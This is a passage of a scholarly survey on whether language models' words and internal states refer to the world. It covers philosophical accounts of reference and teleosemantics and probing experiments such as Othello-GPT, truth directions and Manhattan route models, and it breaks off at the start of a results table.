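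Green offers an alternative based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar. A person can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb, and the words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled into the shape of those letters would not contain any words, because grammar played no part in forming the shape. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that the words they produce have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "and" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming something.

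Koch responds that a phatic act requires an intention too. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not uttered the word. But the cough is a poor comparison for a language model, because it resembles a word by accident, whereas a model produces words because people used them in its training text. The deciding factor in all these cases seems to be whether the resemblance is accidental. If so, a model may not need to join the community. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication but maintains that its output can have meaning and be true or false.

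### Reference that a copy inherits

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how words can refer to things even when no speaker produced them. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference to the poet. The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative reference, because it was copied from what the biographer wrote. Derivative reference doesn't require anyone to intend it. If a page fell out of its binding and flew into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name on the photocopy would still refer to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. If a language model has none of these, its words refer derivatively or not at all.

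But unlike photocopiers, language models often write sentences that no one has written before. To explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs. A unigram model copies single words at random from its training text. When it copies "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, just as it would in a photocopy. The strings of words it produces are nearly always gibberish, though very occasionally it will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Lederman and Mahowald judge that the individual words in that string have meaning but the string as a whole does not, because nothing in the process connects the way the words fit together with the way people put sentences together.

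Another program takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with one drawn at random from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might return "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought of it before, but it is clearly a meaningful sentence about Obama. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, but they form a sentence because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input.

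Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity and give a rough test for it: the output would reliably have a certain property if the input had it, and would lack the property if the input lacked it. For language models, they propose intelligibility as the relevant property. Correct grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore be meaningful, with the words inheriting their reference from human text and the sentence as a whole inheriting its intelligibility.

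The weak point in Lederman and Mahowald's account is that they do not analyse intelligibility any further, though it is close to what they are trying to explain. They do give a good reason for saying that a model copies words, even though it calculates probabilities for tokens that are often only parts of words. A photocopier responds only to ink, but it reliably produces words when given words. Similarly, a program that worked letter by letter would produce meaningful words if it was sensitive enough to how letters form words in its data.

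If this account is right, a model that outputs "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1887" has produced a false statement about the tower. Lederman and Mahowald say that if nobody could explain how new text gets its meaning, it might have been attractive to agree with sceptics such as Ostertag and Titus that a model's text means nothing. Because the account explains this without requiring the model to have a mind, they see less reason to dismiss the appearance of meaning.

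### A name for something new

Lederman and Mahowald worked out this account partly to defend an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors, who compare language models to libraries and printing presses. On this view, which Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans share, a model is a cultural technology that passes on information people have produced, not an agent with ideas of its own. The writer Ted Chiang has similarly compared prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from the text that follows them. Derivative reference suits the cultural technology view because it explains how a model's new sentences can be meaningful without an author who means them.

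The reference of newly invented names is harder to explain through human use. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts under that name so that the user could guess who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died on the scaffold during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training data.

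Most of the descriptions around the name also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not Saint-Just, it can't just be short for those descriptions, even though they consist of ordinary inherited words. Something else must explain why it refers to him.

Lederman and Mahowald also suggest a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. Even the things named would not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to succeed but report no trial, and they note that showing how reliable such behaviour is would take much more work.

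A library doesn't produce names for things that are not in its books, so anyone who holds the library view has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities, two of which are the people who rated the model's answers during training and the model's developers. The raters might supply the intentions, but models without that training also seem to produce meaningful text. The developers might supply them, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of yet. But then two identical models could differ in whether their words mean anything, if one team meant to build a chatbot and the other only wanted to measure the probability of sentences.

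The user is a third possibility, since whoever writes the prompt wants the invented name to stand for somebody. Lederman and Mahowald answer that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre even if the prompt had been generated at random. They think the reader is the most promising candidate. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that words can have meaning because of how readers would understand them. But readers would also understand a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand, and that sentence supposedly has no meaning.

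These objections depend on intuitions about unusual cases, and supporters of the library view don't have to share them. In the actual test, a person wrote the prompt. If nobody had, "Marion Starlight" would not obviously refer to anyone. A supporter could also accept derivative reference for ordinary output but deny that invented names refer at all. Lederman and Mahowald recognise this option, but say its drawback is that it treats apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

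Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the model may have intended the name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They base this on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. Gravity explains a falling apple at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it makes better predictions, so the apple has no such desire. But a desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup far more simply than their cell biology would. If we suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer further questions about her. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become more confident that models have intentions. This is a modest conclusion, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and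 spiders have beliefs and desires too.

The argument depends on the strength of the predictions. An experimenter could check whether a model sticks to Robespierre through a long series of questions or drifts towards Saint-Just when the questions fit him better. Even a model that never drifted might not need intentions, because some internal state associated with Robespierre could persist while the model wrote its answers. Lederman and Mahowald accept that new names are also evidence for internal representations of this more general kind. A later section discusses what would make such a state be about Robespierre.

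### Which Paris?

The theories so far don't explain how a model uses an inherited name for the right thing. "Paris" has one history that leads to the capital of France and another that leads to a town in Texas. Green mentions "Aristotle", which can refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If both uses are common in the training data, the name is ambiguous in the model's output too. In a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, it would refer to the philosopher, but in other sentences there may be no fact about which man it refers to. People also sometimes use ambiguous names without noticing, so Green doesn't see this as a special problem for models.

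The physicist Joo Yull Rhee offers a fuller account in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026), arguing that philosophers rely too heavily on the picture of a single link between a word and an object. We can't inspect such a link in other people, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can describe the city, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. In people, it draws on memories, perception and feelings, while a model can acquire only a derivative version from the traces these have left in text.

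According to Rhee, training spreads such a profile across many of the network's weights, and the surrounding words determine which parts of it become active. The profile can't be a single stored entry, because the network has to respond differently to "Paris" after a mention of the Louvre than before the word "Texas". One of the main pieces of evidence is the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, in which researchers found a pattern that goes with the bridge's whole name, even though the name reaches the model as several tokens.

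This plausibly explains how a model distinguishes the two cities, but it is less convincing as an account of reference. Luke has almost no profile of Peano but still refers to him. A model could have a detailed profile of Sherlock Holmes, with an address, a violin and a friend called Watson, although no such person existed. To explain why one profile is about a real city and another is about nobody, Rhee still needs the history of how people have used the names. Rhee does say the account is meant to extend externalism, not replace it.

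### The title of a paper that nobody wrote

Suppose a model supports its answer about the Eiffel Tower by citing an article called "Rivet Corrosion in the Eiffel Tower, 1889–1914", attributed to a real historian, and no such article exists. On any account that allows a model's words to refer, "the Eiffel Tower" in the title refers to the tower, and "corrosion" has its usual meaning. A reader can also tell from the title what the article would be about. The model has put familiar words into a familiar kind of title, which is similar to what the name-swapping program did.

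But a title also names a piece of writing, and as a name this one refers to nothing. On Kripke's account, a name gets its reference when someone gives it to a thing that is present or to whatever fits a description. Nobody ever gave this title to an article, and no article fits the details in the citation. Even if the model has intentions, and might have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, there is no article it could have intended this title to refer to. The historian's name does refer, however, so the citation makes a false claim about a real person.

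A garbled citation is different from a fabricated one. If a model learned of a real article from other people's references to it and then gives the wrong year, it is in Luke's position. It has cited the real article and made a mistake about it. Whether a citation refers to an article depends on whether it descends from earlier mentions of that article, not on how many details are right. One citation could therefore misdescribe a real article while another with the same number of errors names nothing. A library catalogue can't always distinguish them, because it lists existing works and doesn't record where the model got its words.

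## What would make an internal state about the world

A photocopy of a page can refer to the Eiffel Tower although nothing inside the photocopier tracks the tower. Rhee worries that reference seems too thin if a language model's words refer only because their history leads back through the training data to some human use. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether there is a stronger connection, in which states inside the network, such as its vectors, are about things in the world regardless of how anybody interprets them. If so, the sentences that these states help to produce also have a meaning of their own. They call this question the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and approach it with a theory that philosophers first developed for simple animals.

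### The frog and the fly

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. The firing carries information about flies because flies cause it. But information in this sense is everywhere. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Cojocariu points out, and nobody thinks the rings are about its age.

Teleosemantics explains the difference by the cells' evolutionary history. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the approach arrived in the mid-1980s with works by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, and it uses biological function to explain how a purely physical system could represent anything. Frogs whose cells fired at flies ate better and left more offspring than frogs whose cells fired at shadows. Today's frogs have the cells because the cells responded to flies, so detecting flies is the cells' function,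 just as pumping blood is a heart's function.

A function also makes error possible. If the frog's cells fire when someone flicks a pellet past it, the cells have failed to perform their function, and the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Without the history, we could say only that the cells respond to both flies and pellets, and neither response would be a mistake. A state can be about something without being right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may benefit from a predator detector that gives many false alarms, since a single miss could be fatal.

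It is less clear whether the frog's state is about flies, food, or small dark things that move. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* looks for the answer in the response a signal produces. Vervet monkeys run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another, and look down at a third. On Papineau's account, each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive: the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake. By the same reasoning, the frog's state should be about food, since striking at a pellet does the frog no good. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, but a similar worry matters for language models.

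### The two conditions

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state is about a thing if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

The system must also use the information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire for a system only if the system uses the smoke to guide its response to fire.

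They regard the first condition as the easy part, because the text a model trains on carries traces of the world its writers live in. Even word order can carry such traces. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for instance, the verbs are in the order the events happened.

The second condition is harder to meet because of what training rewards. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on what that token was, not on anything outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that a model can also acquire an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. They offer one argument from fine-tuning and a much more tentative one from pretraining (the first round of training, on human text).

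### Selection by fine-tuning

In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward case. In the paper's simplified example, judges compare a model's answers and choose based only on which has more truth and fewer falsehoods. Suppose one answer dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and the other to 1887. Which answer wins depends on when the tower was completed, not on which sentence is more common in English. Internal states that help the model give true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry, as the frog's cells persisted because of the flies.

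An unreliable model can still have internal states about the tower, provided that training selected those states for carrying information about it. When the model outputs a made-up date, those states fail to perform their function.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes the two kinds of training. Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning on human ratings tends to weed out inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that internal states could become beliefs through such fine-tuning, since truth becomes part of the standard for judging them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, leave open whether models understand, know or believe anything.

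The philosopher Grindrod objected in the journal *Synthese* in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about things, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because many simple animals have states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any such states. This answer seems right, but fine-tuning mostly adjusts states that pretraining has already built, and the theory needs to explain why those particular states are there. If pretraining built a state and fine-tuning left it in place, it is debatable how much of the state's function comes from fine-tuning.

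### Selection by pretraining

The argument from pretraining would avoid that difficulty. People can describe the same situation in an enormous number of ways. A network could memorise the descriptions one by one, or it could infer what situation a text describes and predict the wording from that. The second strategy needs far fewer weights, so training favours it. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that text prediction "may sometimes be enough".

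In one example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists do not show the board, but which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are. The network developed internal states that track the position, and its move predictions depend on those states. A later section describes the experiments.

Training rewarded this network only for predicting text, but its internal states can still be about the world. Evolution likewise rewarded the frog's ancestors only for leaving offspring, yet the frog's cells are for detecting flies, because flies explain why frogs with those cells left more offspring. The test for the network is whether tracking the world explains its success better than tracking patterns in text would. In Othello it plausibly does, since the position determines exactly which moves are legal. In ordinary prose, knowing which words tend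 to occur near "Eiffel Tower" may be enough to predict most sentences about the tower, in which case training doesn't select for a state that tracks it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit the claim to certain domains and describe the evidence for ordinary language models as less clear-cut than the evidence from games.

A further suggestion concerns examples in a prompt. If a user lists some colour words with their numerical colour codes, a model can often supply the code for a new word. It may do this through something like a short learning process while it computes its answer, and that process might select internal states by a standard outside language. This suggestion is even more speculative. A colour code is also a symbol, so the example shows that the model can match one notation with another. Showing that its internal states are about colours requires a further argument.

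### Two identical networks

Because the second condition concerns history, two networks with the same weights can differ in whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence and illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a network's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. The untrained network would give the same answers about the Eiffel Tower, but its states would have no causal connection with the tower and no functions, so nothing would make some of its answers correct and others incorrect. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change that.

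In a second version, pretraining alone happens to produce the weights that the other network reached only after fine-tuning. This network does have a training history, so its states can be about whatever pretraining selected them to track. But the states that fine-tuning grounded in the other network would be ungrounded in this one.

Many readers will find it odd that a sentence could be true when one network produces it, but neither true nor false when an exact duplicate of that network does. Critics raise the same objection to teleosemantics, using the example of an animal's exact duplicate created by lightning in a swamp. For language models, this also matters in practice, because inspecting the weights could never be enough to show that the second condition holds.

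### Why images and bodies are not enough

On this theory, a model's internal states can be about the world without a camera or a robot arm, because training on text can meet both conditions. Adding such a device would not be enough, because extra inputs do not by themselves give those states the right history.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. Its states carry information about the things in the photographs, but training rewarded it only for correct matches. They therefore doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond what matching requires. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their view that pretraining on text prediction can select for states that track whatever the text describes. Matching pictures with captions might do so as well, and more easily, since a picture of the tower shows its shape.

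Coelho Mollo and Millière's case about robots is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction, such as to fetch a drink, into simple steps, and separate software moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so attaching the robot gives the model's states no new functions. By contrast, developers of newer systems such as RT-2 train a single network on images, instructions and the movements that achieve a goal. This training can select for states because they help the robot pick up the right object. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems have since moved in this direction, and give Google's Gemini Robotics as an example.

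### Whether raters select for truth

The raters who compare answers have only beliefs about the facts, whereas the frog has the fly itself in front of it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues on this basis that teleosemantics counts against the claim that models represent the world. On its account, the states of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a related conclusion from theories of how scientific models represent their subjects. On Ruyant's view, a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have defined, and does not directly represent the world.

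The best reply is that facts about the world help to explain the raters' beliefs. A rater who looks up the Eiffel Tower's date prefers "1889" because builders completed the tower in 1889. The rater's belief explains the reward, so the fact behind it helps to explain why the model's state survived training. Similarly, a frog's cells respond to flies only through an image on the retina, but we do not conclude that the cells are about retinal images.

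However, the comparison with the frog fails when the raters are wrong. Two engineers at Gustave Eiffel's company, Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier, drew up the first design for the Eiffel Tower, but many people believe Eiffel did. Raters who believe this will reward the false answer. Pellets never fed a frog, so they played no part in the survival of the cells, but false answers that raters believed helped shape the model. If the raters' errors were common enough, approval would explain the surviving states better than truth does.

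The objection's strength therefore depends on how the developers checked the answers. It is strong where raters judged by impression, weaker where they consulted good sources, and weakest where no one's opinion decided the reward, as when a program runs the model's code to see whether it works. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things about the world without having states directed at it. If that is right, a model could be competent even if its internal states are not about the world.

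### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, objects that even conscientious raters would not give a fine-tuned model its own connection to the world. A frog that misses a fly goes hungry, whereas the model only receives a number that makes similar text more or less probable, so the only connection to the world is the raters'. In Cojocariu's view, teleosemantics worked for animals only because selection depended on the needs of the same creature that had the internal states.

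The theory may not need this restriction. A handler can train a dog to sit when it smells explosives. The dog works for treats and gets nothing from the explosives, and the handler decides what counts as success. Still, the state that makes the dog sit seems to be about explosives. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply more generally that the problem was whether a model's states have meaning of their own, not whether they acquired it without help.

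The dog does smell the explosives, though, and Cojocariu's other argument is about this direct contact. The frog's cells stop firing if the fly disappears. Past fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no present fire controls its states. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words like "heavy" and "outside" changes with their surroundings, while the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. The model can change only when someone gives it new text.

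This difference between models and frogs is real, but it doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The map is useless there because it is still about Earth. Much human thought is no better connected to its objects. A historian's beliefs about a building that burned down centuries ago don't vary with the building, but they are still about it.

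### Encounters with things

Cojocariu's broader view, that living creatures connect with things before they have language, is also an objection to teleosemantics as a whole. Mann (2021) discusses an older form of the objection, which draws on the claim by the philosophers Hutto and Myin that basic minds are directed at things without representing them. If Hutto and Myin are right, teleosemantics is wrong about the frog too, and it matters much less whether a language model satisfies the theory.

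Harnad responded to the 2023 preprint of the vector grounding paper in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He estimates that a starting set of around 1,000 words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But a speaker has to ground that starting set directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things the words refer to. He argues that blind people can learn about colour from what sighted people tell them because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A model trained only on text has no starting set, so its words have meaning only for us. Harnad thinks a robot with a language model might ground its words if it could learn to deal with things by itself.

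Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding only ties one representation to another. This objection works against Harnad's original idea of linking words with images, but in the blog post he asks for an ability to deal with actual apples, which is not a link between two representations. He also asks what words mean to the system, while his opponents have set understanding aside. Both sides could be right, since a model might have a state that is about the Eiffel Tower even if the words mean nothing to it.

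### Thermostats

Two commenters on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post thought the conditions were too easy to meet. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak mentioned PID controllers, devices that can hold an oven at a set temperature by continually correcting the error. Engineers tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success, as they do with a chatbot.

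A thermostat would qualify in much the same way. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, the designer chose the strip for that reason, and the device uses the bend to switch the heating on. If the strip is damaged, the thermostat can get the temperature wrong. A defender of the theory can accept that the strip represents the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière already hold that neurons in the visual system represent edges without understanding anything about them. This reply is consistent, but it means simple devices can meet the conditions. A language model that meets them has states that can be right or wrong about the world, but it may have nothing else in common with a person who knows when the tower was completed.

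### What an experiment would have to show

In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the right theory for artificial networks may differ from the one for animals. But they think any good theory should separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, and help predict what happens when someone alters an internal state. These requirements give three tests for an experimenter's claim to have found a state that represents the Eiffel Tower.

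The state must do more than correlate with the tower. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from the network's activity. But a probe might succeed only because the state follows the word "Eiffel" or any talk of Paris. To check, the experimenter should describe the tower without naming it, and could also use the name for a different subject, such as the replica in Las Vegas. The state may also follow a category that people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's content is partly or wholly alien to us, in which case a probe for "the Eiffel Tower" would find only the nearest match.

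The network must also use the state. Suppose a state seems to represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris, and an experimenter changes it to represent the tower as being in Rome. The model's answers about the nearest river and the local language should change to match. If nothing changes, the information was present but the model didn't use it to produce its output. If only the word "Paris" changes, the state may only be a preference for that word.

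Finally, the state must be able to misrepresent. Suppose that a passage describes the replica, but the state becomes active and the model gives the height of the tower in Paris. This looks like a mistake about which tower the passage describes, but one could also say that the state represents either tower and was correct to become active, just as one could say that the frog's cells detect flies or pellets. To rule this out, the experimenter needs to know which responses training rewarded. Nobody can learn that by examining a finished chatbot, but it is much easier to learn for a small network whose whole training history is available. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses small language models for this kind of purpose, as "laboratory organisms" for a theory of which representations training selects.

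## Experiments that look for the world inside the network

To show that a state inside a network represents the Eiffel Tower, an experimenter first has to find the state. The usual tool is a probe, which reads a property off the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property. Further experiments must test whether the network uses that information and whether the state can be wrong. The most complete set of such experiments concerns a board game.

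### How a probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for the locations of places in Llama 2, a family of open models. They ran each place name through a model and saved the activations at the name's last token, which gives a long list of numbers per name. Let A be a table with one such list in each row, and let Y hold the true latitude and longitude of each place. The probe is a table of weights, W, that minimises

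‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the probe's predictions, AW. The second keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit coincidences in the training names. The researchers then apply the same weights to new names. If the predicted coordinates are close to the real ones, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover a place's location.

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose it has to label words as nouns or verbs. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could simply learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb", whatever the word is doing in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is a control task, in which each word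 gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The idea is that a probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. Researchers train a second probe on the control task and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting networks, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. If selectivity is low, the probe may have exploited something else. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

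The measure is also flawed, because a high score on random labels doesn't prove that the probe learned a task entirely by itself. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored about 94 percent on parts of speech and 74 percent on random labels. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The random-label score was probably high because activations identify the word, which helps a probe predict any label that depends only on the word.

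Researchers also need a control that fits the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two open models to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

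Researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses what the probe finds, because even a perfect control can't show this. They change the activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

### The Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4", one for each square where a player can place a disc. One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection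 of championship games.

On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

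They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares at the best point in the network. On an untrained network, they were wrong about roughly 26 percent, so the probes' added power alone can't explain the result.

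The intervention is the most important part of the study. Given a partial game, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations step by step until the probe reported a different state for one square, such as a black disc in place of a white one. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Predictions made without the edit had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with those moves, counting illegal moves and missing legal ones. With the edit, the average was 0.12. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised sequences of moves can't explain that result, because no legal sequence leads to those positions.

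Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour, whereas the network tracks whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The activation pattern that goes with black on one turn therefore goes with white on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly in the best layer. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc just by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. A probe can thus miss a simple internal code if the experimenter describes the world in terms that the network doesn't use.

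Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that a method that used no labelled examples matched these features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

Othello-GPT's internal board state does well by the standards that Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory suggests. The network uses the state, since editing it changes the predicted moves. The state can also be wrong, since after an edit it no longer matches the moves actually played, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. Legal moves depend on the position, so training plausibly selected the state because it tracks the position.

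However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game, so a cruder method may be enough to find them. Edits to the network's internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, and the researchers suggest that the network uses more than one method at once.

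Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves fully determines the board position, while a page about the Eiffel Tower leaves out nearly everything about Paris.

### Places and dates

The best-known maps for ordinary language models are Gurnee and Tegmark's. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which applies their method to organs and bones, describes their three sets of place names, which cover the whole world, the United States and New York City. A comparison with more flexible probes supported their conclusion that Llama 2 represents location in linear form. In a harder test, they left whole regions out of the probe's training and found that the linear features still captured direction.

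They were not the first to probe for geography. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already compared such probes with controls trained on shuffled locations, using the formula

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / control's error)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than its control, and a score of 1 means it makes no errors.

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused their data, including the release dates of 29,503 songs, books and films. It fed names such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" into the smallest Llama 2 model and looked for curved structures as well as straight lines. A straight line would only order the works from old to new, while activations that lie on a curve can also contain separate features for particular periods, and the paper's method recovered several of these. This doesn't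 overturn the original finding, but a single date axis now seems to simplify what the network contains.

These results are good evidence that the activations carry information about where places are. We would expect this from training on text, because people tend to mention neighbouring towns together and place names often reveal the local language. A good probe score alone doesn't show whether the model uses this information when it answers a question.

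If a probe places a town in the wrong state, it's also hard to tell from the probe alone whether the model has the location wrong or the probe misread it. One way to check would be to ask the model for directions to the town. If its answers contain the same mistake, the mistake is probably the model's.

### True and false statements

Other researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements, such as ones that place a city in the right or wrong country. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. When the researchers added the direction to the activations for a false statement, Llama 2 became more likely to label the statement true. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, which a probe alone can't provide.

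Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of truth probe and found that they generalised badly, even to simple negations. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true may also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation was that a probe can learn to detect some other property that goes with truth in its training examples, such as being commonly believed.

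Later work suggests that the failure on negations is less fundamental than it seemed. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better after training on statements together with their negations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two directions in several models that separate true statements from false ones. One works the same way for all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on positive statements learns a mixture of the two, so it misclassifies negated ones.

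Negations also help to separate truth from plausible wording. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but people rarely write it. Separating truth from popular opinion is harder. Many people mistakenly believe that Gustave Eiffel drew up the first design for his tower, and it would be useful to test whether the supposed truth direction classifies this claim as true. If it does, the network's state may misrepresent a fact, or it may correctly represent what people tend to write, and the probing results don't show which.

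### Good routes from an incoherent map

A network can nearly always predict a legal next step without having learned the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, and any column is a legal choice until it is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal choice in more than 99 percent of positions.

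Their own tests use longer continuations. A network that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same position. If two sequences lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after only one of them, and the network should tell the two sequences apart.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks they trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example contained a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The underlying map had 4,580 intersections. They trained some networks on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

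| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same place, same continuations | Finds the continuations that separate two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
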